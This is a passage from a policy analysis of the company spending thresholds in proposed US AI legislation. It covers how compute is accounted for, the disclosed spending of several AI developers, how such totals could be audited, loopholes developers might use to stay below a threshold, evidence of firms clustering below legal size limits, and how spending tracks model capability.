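The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the original package could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Reports up to December 2 mention neither a hearing nor a vote. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report from November 24, Obernolte still hoped for passage before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. The report's description of the legislation is closer to the June draft than to H.R. 9925, so it is uncertain which text he meant.

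A bill that has not passed by the end of a Congress expires, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers in the next Congress, Lau and colleagues report. Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act and incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast.

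## What do company accounts show about spending on compute?

Ball's draft and the FRONTIER Act both assume that a developer can work out its AI spending from its accounts. Several developers' accounts became public during 2026 through stock market listings or leaks. They give a good idea of what these companies spend on computing, but show much less about how much of that went into training models. One difficulty is that the same chips can enter the accounts at different times and in different amounts, depending on how the developer obtained them.

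### How accounts record computing

American companies follow GAAP, which is set out in the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC). Under ASC 730, the section on research and development, a company records research costs as an expense when it incurs them, because the benefits of research are uncertain. This rule covers cloud computing time rented for research. If a developer pays for a year in advance, the unused months stay on its balance sheet as a prepaid asset.

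When a company buys research equipment, it expenses the full price at once only if the equipment has no possible use after the current project. Otherwise, it capitalises the equipment and records depreciation as a research expense while the equipment is used for research. Chips used to train this year's model can also be used to train next year's or run models for customers, so immediate expensing should be rare.

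Under ASC 360, the company itself estimates how many years its equipment will last. In their annual reports for 2024, Amazon said it was shortening its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI was developing quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. A longer estimate lowers the research expense reported each year, even though the company has spent the same amount.

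Leased data centres come under ASC 842. A contract is a lease if it gives the customer control of a particular asset, meaning the right to decide how the asset is used and to receive nearly all of its output. A contract for a cluster that the supplier sets aside for one developer may therefore be a lease, even if it's described as a cloud service. Ordinary cloud time isn't a lease, because the supplier chooses which machines do the work.

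The type of lease also affects research expense. Under an operating lease, the company normally records the same rental cost every year. A finance lease resembles buying on credit, so the company records depreciation and interest separately, and the interest usually appears outside research expense. International standards treat nearly all leases this way. Suppose a developer leases a research cluster for five years at $100 million a year, with an interest rate of 8 percent. After three years, it has recorded $300 million of research expense under an American operating lease but about $240 million under the international rules.

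An investor can also pay for its shares with computing instead of cash. No accounting standard deals specifically with AI credits, but a developer that issues shares for $600 million of cloud credits would ordinarily record a prepaid asset, then an expense as it uses the credits. Free promotional credits work more like a discount, so the developer usually records only what it pays. It is unclear whether computing bought with shares counts as "paid or incurred" under the FRONTIER Act. If the developer also spent $500 million in cash on AI, its total would be $1.1 billion if the credits count and $500 million if they don't.

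Developers can also use cash from an investor to buy computing from that same investor. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon through 2036. These payments appear in the accounts as ordinary purchases, and a spending test would count them in full, even though some of the money came from the supplier.

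### Four totals for one cluster

Suppose a developer buys 30,000 chips for $1.2 billion, or $40,000 each. It expects them to last four years and then have no resale value. The chips run all the time, with 60 percent of their hours going to training and the rest to serving customers. The developer could state its spending after three years in at least four ways.

| Method | Calculation | Three-year total |
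|---|---|---|
| All cash paid | 30,000 × $40,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Training share of cash | 60% × $1.2 billion | $720 million |
| Training share of depreciation | 60% × $300 million × 3 | $540 million |
| Training hours at a market price | 473 million chip-hours × $2 | About $946 million |

Only the first total passes $1 billion. The training hours in the last row are 60 percent of 30,000 chips multiplied by the 26,280 hours in three years.

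The third total would fall to $360 million if the developer expected the chips to last six years instead of four. The fourth would pass $1 billion at a market price of just over $2.11 per chip-hour. It is higher than the second and third because a rental price also has to cover electricity, the building and the supplier's profit, while the chips cost about $1.14 per chip-hour over their four-year life.

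The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the second method. Under Ball's draft, whose test is whether a cost is "predominantly" for research, the whole cluster would arguably count, at $1.2 billion, or $900 million if only yearly charges count. Salaries, data and electricity would add to the figures based on the chip price, so a real developer with this cluster might be covered anyway.

### Dividing a shared cluster

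The 60 percent in this example depends on a choice about how to measure it. Suppose the chips in a $1.8 billion cluster spend half their time on training, 30 percent on serving customers and 20 percent idle. If the developer charges training only for the hours it uses, training's share of the price is $900 million. If the developer divides the idle time in proportion to use, training's share is 62.5 percent, or $1.125 billion. Either method is defensible, since the idle chips may be a reserve for peak customer demand, which is a cost of serving customers, or for the next training run.

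A developer could argue for an even lower figure. If it bought the chips to meet daytime demand and trains models on them only at night, it might count only the extra electricity as the cost of training. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a training run is worth doing, but it would be a poor basis for a legal threshold, because a very large run would appear to cost almost nothing. Laws that refer to costs "attributable" to development don't specify which of these methods to use.

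Published accounts usually do not show how much a developer spent on compute, because the income statement tends to have one line for research and development, and ASC 730 requires a company to disclose the total but not what it paid for. A developer that spent $800 million on compute and $200 million on staff could report the same $1 billion as one that spent the reverse. The line also leaves out some spending, such as the part of the chips' price that the company has not yet depreciated. Under international rules, a company may also have to capitalise some development costs once it can show that the product is feasible and likely to earn money.

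For financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, a new American accounting standard will require listed companies to disclose how much employee pay and depreciation each main expense line contains. Readers will then see how much of research expense is depreciation, including depreciation of chips the company owns. Companies will not have to report rented computing separately, although it is the larger cost for many developers.

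### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, are much smaller than the leading American ones, so accounting choices could matter more to them. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that Zhipu's research expense reached 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, partly because of higher payments for computing and partly because of staff costs, including share awards. The expense was 529 million yuan in 2023 and 2.2 billion in 2024, which brings the three-year total to about 5.9 billion yuan, or roughly $830 million at 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

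Zhipu reports under international accounting standards. It also owns computing hardware, and its research expense includes only the depreciation on that hardware. In mid-2025 the company had 1.36 billion yuan of non-current assets, which are assets it expects to keep for more than a year. If all of these were research hardware, counting their full purchase price instead of depreciation would bring the three-year total to about $1 billion. This overstates the effect, because the assets include other things, but it puts Zhipu close enough to the threshold that an outsider could not tell from its research expense alone whether it was above or below it.

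Zhipu's accounts are unusually detailed about computing. According to Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*, the company spent nearly 1.6 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2025, with more than 70 percent of it, or at least 1.1 billion yuan, going to computing services. Over the same six months, Zhipu recorded only 36 million yuan of computing fees as a cost of serving customers.

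The difference is so large partly because about 85 percent of Zhipu's revenue came from models that run on customers' own premises. Dividing its computing between research and customers is therefore a minor problem. The accounts don't show how much of the research computing produced models that Zhipu released and how much went to experiments or failed runs.

MiniMax spent $70 million on research in 2023, $189 million in 2024 and $250 million in 2025, for a total of $509 million. Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* attributes most of the 2025 increase to cloud services for training. These figures combine training with salaries and other work. Because MiniMax rents its training capacity, the recorded expense should be fairly close to what it paid, and no reasonable treatment of the figures would bring the three-year total near $1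 billion.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has disclosed much larger sums. It filed an S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares to the public, with the American securities regulator on October 26, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. In it, Anthropic gives its total cost of compute and infrastructure and its cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used these figures to estimate the rest of the compute and infrastructure cost.

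| Anthropic's compute costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $119 million | $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last row is the closest available figure for what a spending threshold is meant to measure, and at almost $1 billion a month, it puts Anthropic clearly above the lower threshold. But it also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is plainly AI development when Claude writes code for the next model but probably isn't when it helps the finance department. Anthropic calls its computing "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how it divides the cost, so the serving figure also depends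 on a method that outsiders can't check.

This division could matter at the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold of $10 billion. Anthropic's compute cost $7.33 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which leaves about $5 billion for the second half of that year. Tom's Hardware's estimates put training, research and internal use at about 52 percent of compute in the first half of 2025 and 66 percent in the first half of 2026. If the share for the second half of 2025 was in that range, spending on these uses over the 18 months totals between $9.7 billion and $10.4 billion. Salaries and earlier spending would put Anthropic over $10 billion in either case, so the method of dividing compute would mainly affect when it crossed the threshold.

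Anthropic's net loss and its cash balance are both badly misleading as measures of spending. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of this came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares, so Anthropic records a loss when its value rises. The company's cash balance makes its spending look too low. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The $9.4 billion difference is well below the $16.3 billion that its computing had cost since the start of 2025, because customers' payments covered much of the bill.

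Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That is more than seven times what its computing cost that year. Anthropic records the expense only "as compute becomes available to us", according to the filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. A test of past spending would therefore exclude almost all of these commitments, while one that included planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, would count the part due in the current year.

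Outside estimates of Anthropic's total also differ. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier draft, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, based on the public filing. IBTimes UK notes that the two estimates use different bases, and Anthropic left its own total blank. Anthropic may never spend some of the money. Its contracts with SpaceX's AI business, worth up to $120.5 billion, run into 2029, but Anthropic can leave them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Anthropic's figure for minimum purchase commitments excludes equipment leases, so it omits about $161.2 billion in rent on Broadcom's five-year leases.

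### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and has not published its accounts, but its audited figures for 2025 leaked. The journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. The Microsoft figure helps in estimating how much OpenAI spent on compute, but it does not show whether the money went to training or to running ChatGPT.

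Outside estimates give more detail than the accounts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development. Only a minority of the research compute went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest was used for experiments, other research and unreleased models. Epoch relied largely on press reports and its own estimates of each run's size, so the split is uncertain. Still, a law that counted only final runs, as New York's RAISE Act did when the legislature passed it, would have left out most of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year.

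SpaceX supplies computing to Anthropic and develops its own Grok models. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, in which the company disclosed that it was training Grok 5 at the Colossus II data centre while renting out capacity both there and at Colossus. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for this capacity, after an initial period at a lower rate while the capacity came online.

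A rule that counts the full price of chips at purchase would work badly here. Suppose SpaceX had bought some of these chips to train Grok and then rented them to Anthropic. SpaceX would have counted the full price as its own AI development, and Anthropic would also count the rent. Each company would have spent its own money, but SpaceX's total would include computing that Anthropic used. If the rule counted yearly depreciation according to actual use, SpaceX could leave out the months when Anthropic had the chips, but the full cost of chips that SpaceX did use for training would take years to appear in its total.

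### Seven principles for counting

If accounts allow so many answers, a law needs its own rules about what to count. Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier propose seven principles for such rules in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*:

1. Count all the technical costs and computing that a developer uses in a project.
2. Leave out the cost of free, openly available resources that others made.
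3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and computing, either of which is enough to trigger the law.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

The first principle is the main point of dispute with the Frontier Model Forum. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum recommends counting only end-to-end training and excluding repeated computation and discarded branches, the versions of a model that a developer tries and abandons. Casper and colleagues object that a developer often trains several versions and keeps the best one. The developer needs the rejected versions to make that choice, even though they contribute nothing to the final model's weights.

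Which side is right depends on what the figure is for. If a regulator wants to predict one model's abilities, the Forum's approach makes some sense, because repeating a week of training after a crash doesn't make the model more capable. But a company spending threshold is meant to identify frontier developers, and failed runs and rejected versions are good evidence that a company is one. Casper and his co-authors admit that their own rule is unclear about basic research, which a developer may do without knowing which model will use it.

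Their second principle needs a safeguard, because a developer could otherwise publish a half-finished model, download it and treat the earlier work as a free resource. They suggest that regulators could still count anything the same developer released in roughly the six months before the new project began.

The third principle conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which counts spending on security and evaluation. Casper and his co-authors want to avoid discouraging safety work, such as removing child abuse material from training data and testing for national security risks. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and more useful. They would therefore exempt only safety work that does not improve the model's capabilities, and require the developer to justify each exemption in its report.

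For the sixth principle, they point out that a developer can partly substitute money for computing. Data written by people is expensive but needs no computing, while data generated by a model is cheap but needs a lot of it. If the law applies only to developers that pass both thresholds, a developer could choose a mix of data that keeps it below one of them. Avoiding the law is harder if passing either threshold is enough. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to pass both, so it lacks this protection.

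These principles would need changes to fit a company spending threshold. Casper and his co-authors define development as preparing data, training models, building the software around them and testing the results, and exclude staff, operations and hardware purchases. The $1.2 billion price of the 30,000 chips in the earlier example would therefore not count. The developer would need another way to value the computing it used, and the market-price method, which gave $946 million, is probably the closest fit.

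### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million figure

DeepSeek-V3 is a well-known example of how much a reported cost depends on which expenses it includes. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024 and reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. According to Casper and his co-authors, V3 learned partly by distillation from a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1. They call the reported figure misleadingly low because it leaves out the cost of training R1.

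DeepSeek was more open about its calculation than this criticism suggests. In its technical report, it multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It also stated that this figure covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research or experiments on the model's design and data. Readers who took $6 million as the full cost of developing V3 ignored that caveat.

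Casper and his co-authors correctly note that the figure excludes the cost of training the teacher model, but this may not be the largest omission. DeepSeek later reported spending only about $294,000 to turn V3's base model into R1. The teacher for V3 may have been an earlier version with a different cost, but if the costs were similar, research and staff would have cost far more than the teacher.

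The reported training cost also uses an assumed rental price instead of the purchase price of DeepSeek's chips. The company trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $61 million, 11 times the reported training cost. DeepSeek needed them for V3 for only about two months and could use them for other work afterwards, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole price to V3. A test based on the company's total spending would count the purchase once.

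An itemised report, the fifth principle, would make figures like this easier to use. DeepSeek would list the final run, the teacher model, the experiments and any purchased data separately instead of giving a single number for V3, and would explain each estimate and exemption. A regulator could then add up the items that count under the law, even if DeepSeek had chosen a different total.

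## Who would check the figure, and how could a developer stay below it?

Under the main bills, the developer itself produces the figures in an itemised report, so the report's reliability depends on the developer. Ball's draft refers to audited financial statements, but these don't provide an outside check on the relevant figure, because an auditor who signs a company's accounts gives no opinion on how much of its spending went to frontier AI.

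### What a financial auditor's opinion covers

An auditor gives reasonable assurance that the financial statements as a whole contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, mainly investors and lenders. Auditors use judgement to set the limit, and a common rule of thumb for a profitable company is 5 percent of pre-tax profit. By that rule, the limit for a technology group with a pre-tax profit of $5 billion a year is about $250 million. Errors just below the limit in each of three years would add up to almost $750 million, or nearly three quarters of Ball's threshold.

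Many errors in the spending total would not be misstatements in a company's published accounts. If a company moves $300 million from "frontier research" to "advertising research" in its internal records, its total research expense and profit stay the same.

Audited accounts are more useful for ruling companies out. A company that reports a total of $400 million in research expense and capital spending over three years has almost certainly not spent $1 billion on frontier AI. If it reports $3 billion, the accounts show only that it might have.

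### Other ways to check the total

The most thorough option is a separate attestation. The developer would state in writing that it had spent, say, $940 million on covered work in the past 36 months, and an accountant would give an opinion on that number. The limit for errors could then be $10 million instead of $250 million.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a precedent for adding an attestation to the ordinary audit. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting and an outside auditor to attest to them. According to Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, companies and auditors at first had no guidance on how to do this, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) postponed the deadlines several times. Unless the law first settled how to count purchased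 chips and shared data centres, an accountant attesting to AI spending would have the same problem, with no rule to test the number against.

A cheaper option is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the regulator lists the steps and the accountant reports the results without giving an opinion. For example, the accountant could trace the 50 largest computing invoices to the company's ledger and recalculate the research share of a data centre from its usage logs. The regulator would then decide whether the total was right. It could also judge the total from the kind of itemised report that Casper and his co-authors propose, though it would have to trust the entries or test some of them itself.

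Regulators can also compare the total with physical evidence. A developer that has run 20,000 chips continuously for three years has used about 526 million chip-hours, which would cost about $1.05 billion at $2 an hour. If it reports only $400 million of AI development, the regulator can ask what the chips were used for the rest of the time. Cloud invoices and suppliers' sales records would help the regulator count the chips. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. That measure is meant for export controls and would confirm where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what. Only the developer's own logs are likely to show whether a chip was used to train a model or to serve customers.

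These checks matter most for companies that claim to be just below the threshold, since those above it have already accepted the duties. Registration under the FRONTIER Act doesn't cover these companies, because it applies only to large frontier developers. Registrants must also give their names, offices, contacts and owners, but not their spending. A law could instead require a short spending report from every developer above $500 million, and an attestation from those above $800 million. There would probably be few enough developers above $500 million for a regulator to read every report.

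The yearly compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act examines how well a large developer follows its framework, including its internal controls, not how much it spends. The audit firm must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, which an ordinary accounting firm may lack. The audit also begins only after the developer accepts that the law covers it, so it can't catch a company that wrongly put its spending at $990 million.

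### Splitting the work between companies

The simplest way to stay below a spending threshold is to divide the work between two companies. Ball's draft and the FRONTIER Act both address this by adding up the spending of affiliates, but they define "affiliate" differently.

Ball's definition of control covers both direct and indirect control, and 25 percent of the votes or some other controlling influence is enough. The weak point is in the spending test, which adds up the spending of "affiliates under common control". Read strictly, this phrase covers two sister companies but not a parent and its subsidiary, because they need not share a controlling owner. A court would probably read it more broadly, because otherwise any parent could avoid the law by moving half of its research into a subsidiary.

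The FRONTIER Act has a more serious drafting problem. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an affiliate as an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that is controlled by or under common control with another entity through an intermediary. A parent might spend $600 million on AI and directly own a laboratory that spends another $600 million. Read literally, the definition does not make them affiliates, because there is no intermediary, so neither reaches $1 billion. If the parent owned the laboratory through a holding company, they would be affiliates with a combined total of $1.2 billion.

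The drafters probably did not intend this. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) quotes the SEC's definition of an affiliate, which covers a person that controls another "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". The FRONTIER Act's wording looks like this definition with the first half missing. A court might supply the missing words, but a developer could argue that Congress left them out on purpose. Trahan's revision of the bill could restore them. The Act's definitions also don't explain what counts as control, so it is unclear whether a 30 percent shareholder would qualify.

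Companies do use this kind of discretion. Under the SEC's rules, shares held by affiliates don't count when determining whether a company is large enough to need an auditor's attestation under Sarbanes-Oxley. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study of 716 companies by Feng Gao, which found that those likely to face higher compliance costs classified more shares as belonging to affiliates. An AI developer would instead have an incentive to recognise as few affiliates as possible.

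### Joint ventures and payment in shares

A joint venture can avoid even a broad affiliate rule if enough partners share it. Suppose five companies each spend $850 million on AI over three years and also contribute $180 million each to a venture, which spends the $900 million on training. Each partner holds 20 percent, which is below Ball's limit, so the draft would not add a partner's spending to the venture's unless that partner controlled it in some other way. A partner without control usually records its contribution as an investment, not as a research expense. Under Ball's test, each partner would be at $850 million and the venture at $900 million, although together they had spent $5.15 billion.

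The FRONTIER Act is more likely to cover the partners, because it counts amounts "paid" that are attributable to AI development, however the company records them. A contribution that pays for training arguably fits, and would bring each partner to $1.03 billion. But the definition doesn't mention joint ventures, and a partner could say that it paid for an investment rather than for AI development.

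Ball's draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act when a cloud company supplies computing in return for shares. The computing ordinarily becomes an expense under GAAP, so it should count as a contracted service under Ball's draft. If the supplier received 25 percent of the votes, its own frontier AI spending could count too. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first passed also keep developers from using such deals to stay below the threshold, because they use market prices. The FRONTIER Act's treatment of such computing is unclear, but it could do the same by counting the fair value of whatever a developer receives in exchange for shares.

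### Payment dates and allocation

Paying a cloud bill late does little to keep a developer below the threshold under either federal text, because both GAAP and the FRONTIER Act recognise a cost once the developer has used the service and owes the money. Postponing a purchase can work. For example, a developer could buy $800 million of training chips in January 2027, spend $5 million a month on everything else, and need another $800 million of chips three years later. If it buys them in December 2029, its total under the Act reaches $1.78 billion. If it waits until January 2030, the first purchase leaves the 36-month window as the second enters, and the total never exceeds $980 million. No text fully prevents this, but a company that buys chips only once every three years is unlikely to stay at the frontier.

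A developer can more easily adjust how it allocates costs, since that requires no change in what the company does. Under Ball's draft, it could describe some of its research as too specialised to count. The FRONTIER Act prevents this by counting all AI development, but both texts still let a developer assign more of the cost of a shared data centre to serving customers. One remedy is to require developers to use the same method every year and explain any change. Another is to compare the total with the company's tax records. American companies can claim a tax credit for research, so they have a reason to classify costs as research on their tax returns. A developer that claimed the credit on $1.3 billion of computing and wages for AI would struggle to explain to a safety regulator why only $900 million was AI development.

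### Building on another developer's model

A developer can also save money by starting from someone else's model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators who use operations thresholds allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model, and of 20 to 76 percent when it expands a smaller model into a larger one. The paper also recommends counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because at roughly that point a model's performance improves by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, SB 1047's main threshold, the bill's final fine-tuning limit of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30 percent of the original training compute, twice the share the paper recommends.

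If costs fall in proportion to computing, a developer with a tenfold saving could spend $150 million to get a model that would otherwise have cost $1.5 billion. Pistillo and Villalobos can correct for this by adjusting the count of operations, but the federal spending tests have no similar correction. A company that fine-tunes a rival's frontier model could enter the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, because the count of operations includes the original training. But under either federal text it would need a framework only if its own spending was high enough, because the rival's spending doesn't count.

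SB 1047 went furthest towards closing this route because it had a separate test for fine-tuned models. The RAISE Act, as first passed, exempted small companies that distil other developers' models. A legislature could count the market cost of training the original model towards the spending total, but the rules would then cover many small companies that adapt free models, and the threshold is supposed to exempt such companies.

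### Foreign developers

Ball's definition relies on GAAP, so regulators would have to restate the accounts of foreign developers that use international standards, or accept figures that are not quite comparable. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this by ignoring how a company books its costs. The choice of exchange rate could still decide a close case, since neither definition specifies one. A Chinese developer that spends 7 billion yuan in three years has spent about $986 million at 7.1 yuan to the dollar, but $1.01 billion at 6.9.

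The FRONTIER Act also counts only amounts paid or incurred "in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce usually means commerce between the United States and other countries. A developer in Beijing that pays local staff and a local cloud company could argue that those payments don't count, even if it offers the resulting model to Americans. Ball's spending definition has no such phrase, but courts generally presume that American statutes don't apply abroad unless Congress makes clear that they do.

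Checking the figure may be harder than defining it. American inspectors couldn't fully examine the work of audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong until 2022, even for companies that sold shares in the United States. A private developer with no American listing would have even less reason to show them its accounts.

### What companies did near older size thresholds

Few AI spending rules have taken effect, so the best evidence on avoidance comes from other fields. Economists look for "bunching", an unusually large number of companies just below a legal size threshold.

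One such line is the $75 million public float at which the Sarbanes-Oxley attestation applies. Public float is the market value of a company's shares, excluding those held by insiders and large shareholders. Dharmapala collected the floats that companies reported each year from 1993 to 2015 and counted how many fell in each $1 million band between $50 million and $150 million. He then fitted a smooth curve to the counts in bands away from the line to estimate how many floats would have fallen near it without the rule.

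For 2003 to 2015, Dharmapala found 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 the curve predicted, an excess of about 13 percent. He found no detectable bunching before the rule and almost none after 2009. He concludes that the burden is probably smaller than many critics claim, but adds that his method can't prove this, because companies might also fail to bunch if keeping the float down is expensive.

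Gao and colleagues examined what companies did to keep their float below $75 million. According to Dharmapala's summary, they compared 806 companies below the threshold with 485 that were already subject to the stricter rules and had a market value under $150 million. They also compared each group's behaviour before and after the law. The smaller companies cut investment, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings in their second fiscal quarter, which ends on the date used to measure the float under SEC rules.

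The economists Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu used the bunching of companies just below three float thresholds to estimate the cost of compliance for a company that is only just willing to stay below a threshold to avoid it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) gives their results, including each cost as a share of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

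| Public float | What the threshold triggers | Estimated yearly cost | Share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | $26,000 | 7.8 percent |
| $75 million | Auditor's attestation of internal controls | $122,000 | 1.3 percent |
| $700 million | Loss of relief for newly listed companies | $743,000 | 2.4 percent |

These costs are 10 to 70 percent lower than earlier estimates, partly because companies that answer surveys have a reason to exaggerate. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) similarly estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis, cost banks a substantial amount, but much less than they reported.

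Under Dodd-Frank, a bank with more than $10 billion in assets gets a new consumer regulator and a limit on its debit card fees, and must run yearly stress tests if it stays above the line for four quarters. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets over roughly five years before and after the law. The share of quarterly observations below $10 billion rose from 48 percent before the law to 77 percent after it. Banks just below the line went on to cross it for four consecutive quarters in 25 of 167 cases before the law and 16 of 217 afterwards. Somewhat smaller and larger banks showed no similar shift, which makes it more likely that the law was the cause.

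Most banks seem to have delayed crossing the $10 billion threshold without giving up growth. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks slowed their deposit growth as they approached the threshold and then crossed it by acquiring larger and riskier banks than usual. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. The rules also prevented a holding company from avoiding the threshold by dividing its assets among several smaller banks.

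The studies agree that banks' growth slowed near the size thresholds, but they differ on what banks held back to stay below them. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found slower growth in total loans, while Ballew and colleagues found that banks mainly limited their investment portfolios.

*The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) found that bunching at $50 billion fell after regulators removed that threshold in 2019, and that some appeared at the new thresholds of $100 billion and $250 billion. Several banks still grew past the new thresholds.

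### Would AI developers do the same?

A developer near the $1 billion threshold has less reason to cut research spending if compliance costs little by comparison. Cutting research saves the money it would have cost, so the developer loses only the profit it expected from that research. Suppose this profit is 20 percent of the amount spent and compliance costs $2 million a year, or $6 million over the 36 months. The developer would gain by cutting up to $30 million, because it would lose no more than $6 million in profit. Only companies that planned to spend between $1 billion and $1.03 billion would then have a reason to cut. If compliance cost $20 million a year, the range would extend to $1.3 billion.

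Those figures are invented, and compliance could also delay a release or bring damaging publicity from an audit. But many large developers already write frameworks, which reduces the added cost. Large developers also tend to grow quickly. A developer that spends $40 million a month uses up a $30 million margin in less than a month, while a bank may take years to grow from $9 billion to $10 billion. The second-quarter tactics that Gao and colleagues found would also be of little use, because the FRONTIER Act tests a 36-month total every month.

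An AI developer can lower its counted spending without giving up any research by attributing more of a data centre's cost to customer use. Managers have less control over a company's public float, because it depends partly on the share price, and changing it can harm the business. Low compliance costs therefore make developers unlikely to cut their research to stay below the threshold, but they are less of a reason to expect that developers won't change how they count it.

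Crossing the threshold through an acquisition, as the banks did, could also cause problems in AI. A developer might stay at $950 million until it merged with a rival or bought a very large cluster, and then cross it just before a major training run. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still have 90 days to publish a framework.

Regulators would struggle to detect avoidance from the numbers alone. The New York Fed's researchers could not test for bunching at $50 billion and $250 billion because only a handful of banks were near those thresholds, and there may be even fewer AI developers near $1 billion. A regulator would have to examine each developer's records.

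## How well does spending track capability and risk?

A company's spending is a useful legal test only if it is related to how dangerous the company's models are. Even an accurate total could mislead a regulator, because a company might spend badly and end up with a weak model, or build a very capable model that poses little risk of catastrophe. The link between spending and capability therefore needs separate evidence from the link between capability and risk.

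### The cost of training a frontier model

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). According to Epoch AI, they studied 45 models that ranked among the top ten in training compute at release. They used company disclosures or credible outside reports to work out which chips each developer used, how many and for how long. They calculated the cost as the hardware's depreciation during the final training run plus its electricity. The cost excludes experiments, failed runs and staff, although they found that staff and chips were the two largest expenses for GPT-4 and Gemini.

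*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* also values the computing at cloud rental prices, as SB 1047 would have done. Under this method, costs grew at a similar rate, 2.6 times a year, but were about twice as high on average. The paper treats these higher figures as overestimates because developers usually own their training hardware or rent it under private agreements.

More recent estimates of growth are higher. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found a rate for the largest models that works out at about 2.8 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, puts it at 3.5 times. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the estimates covering different models and years.

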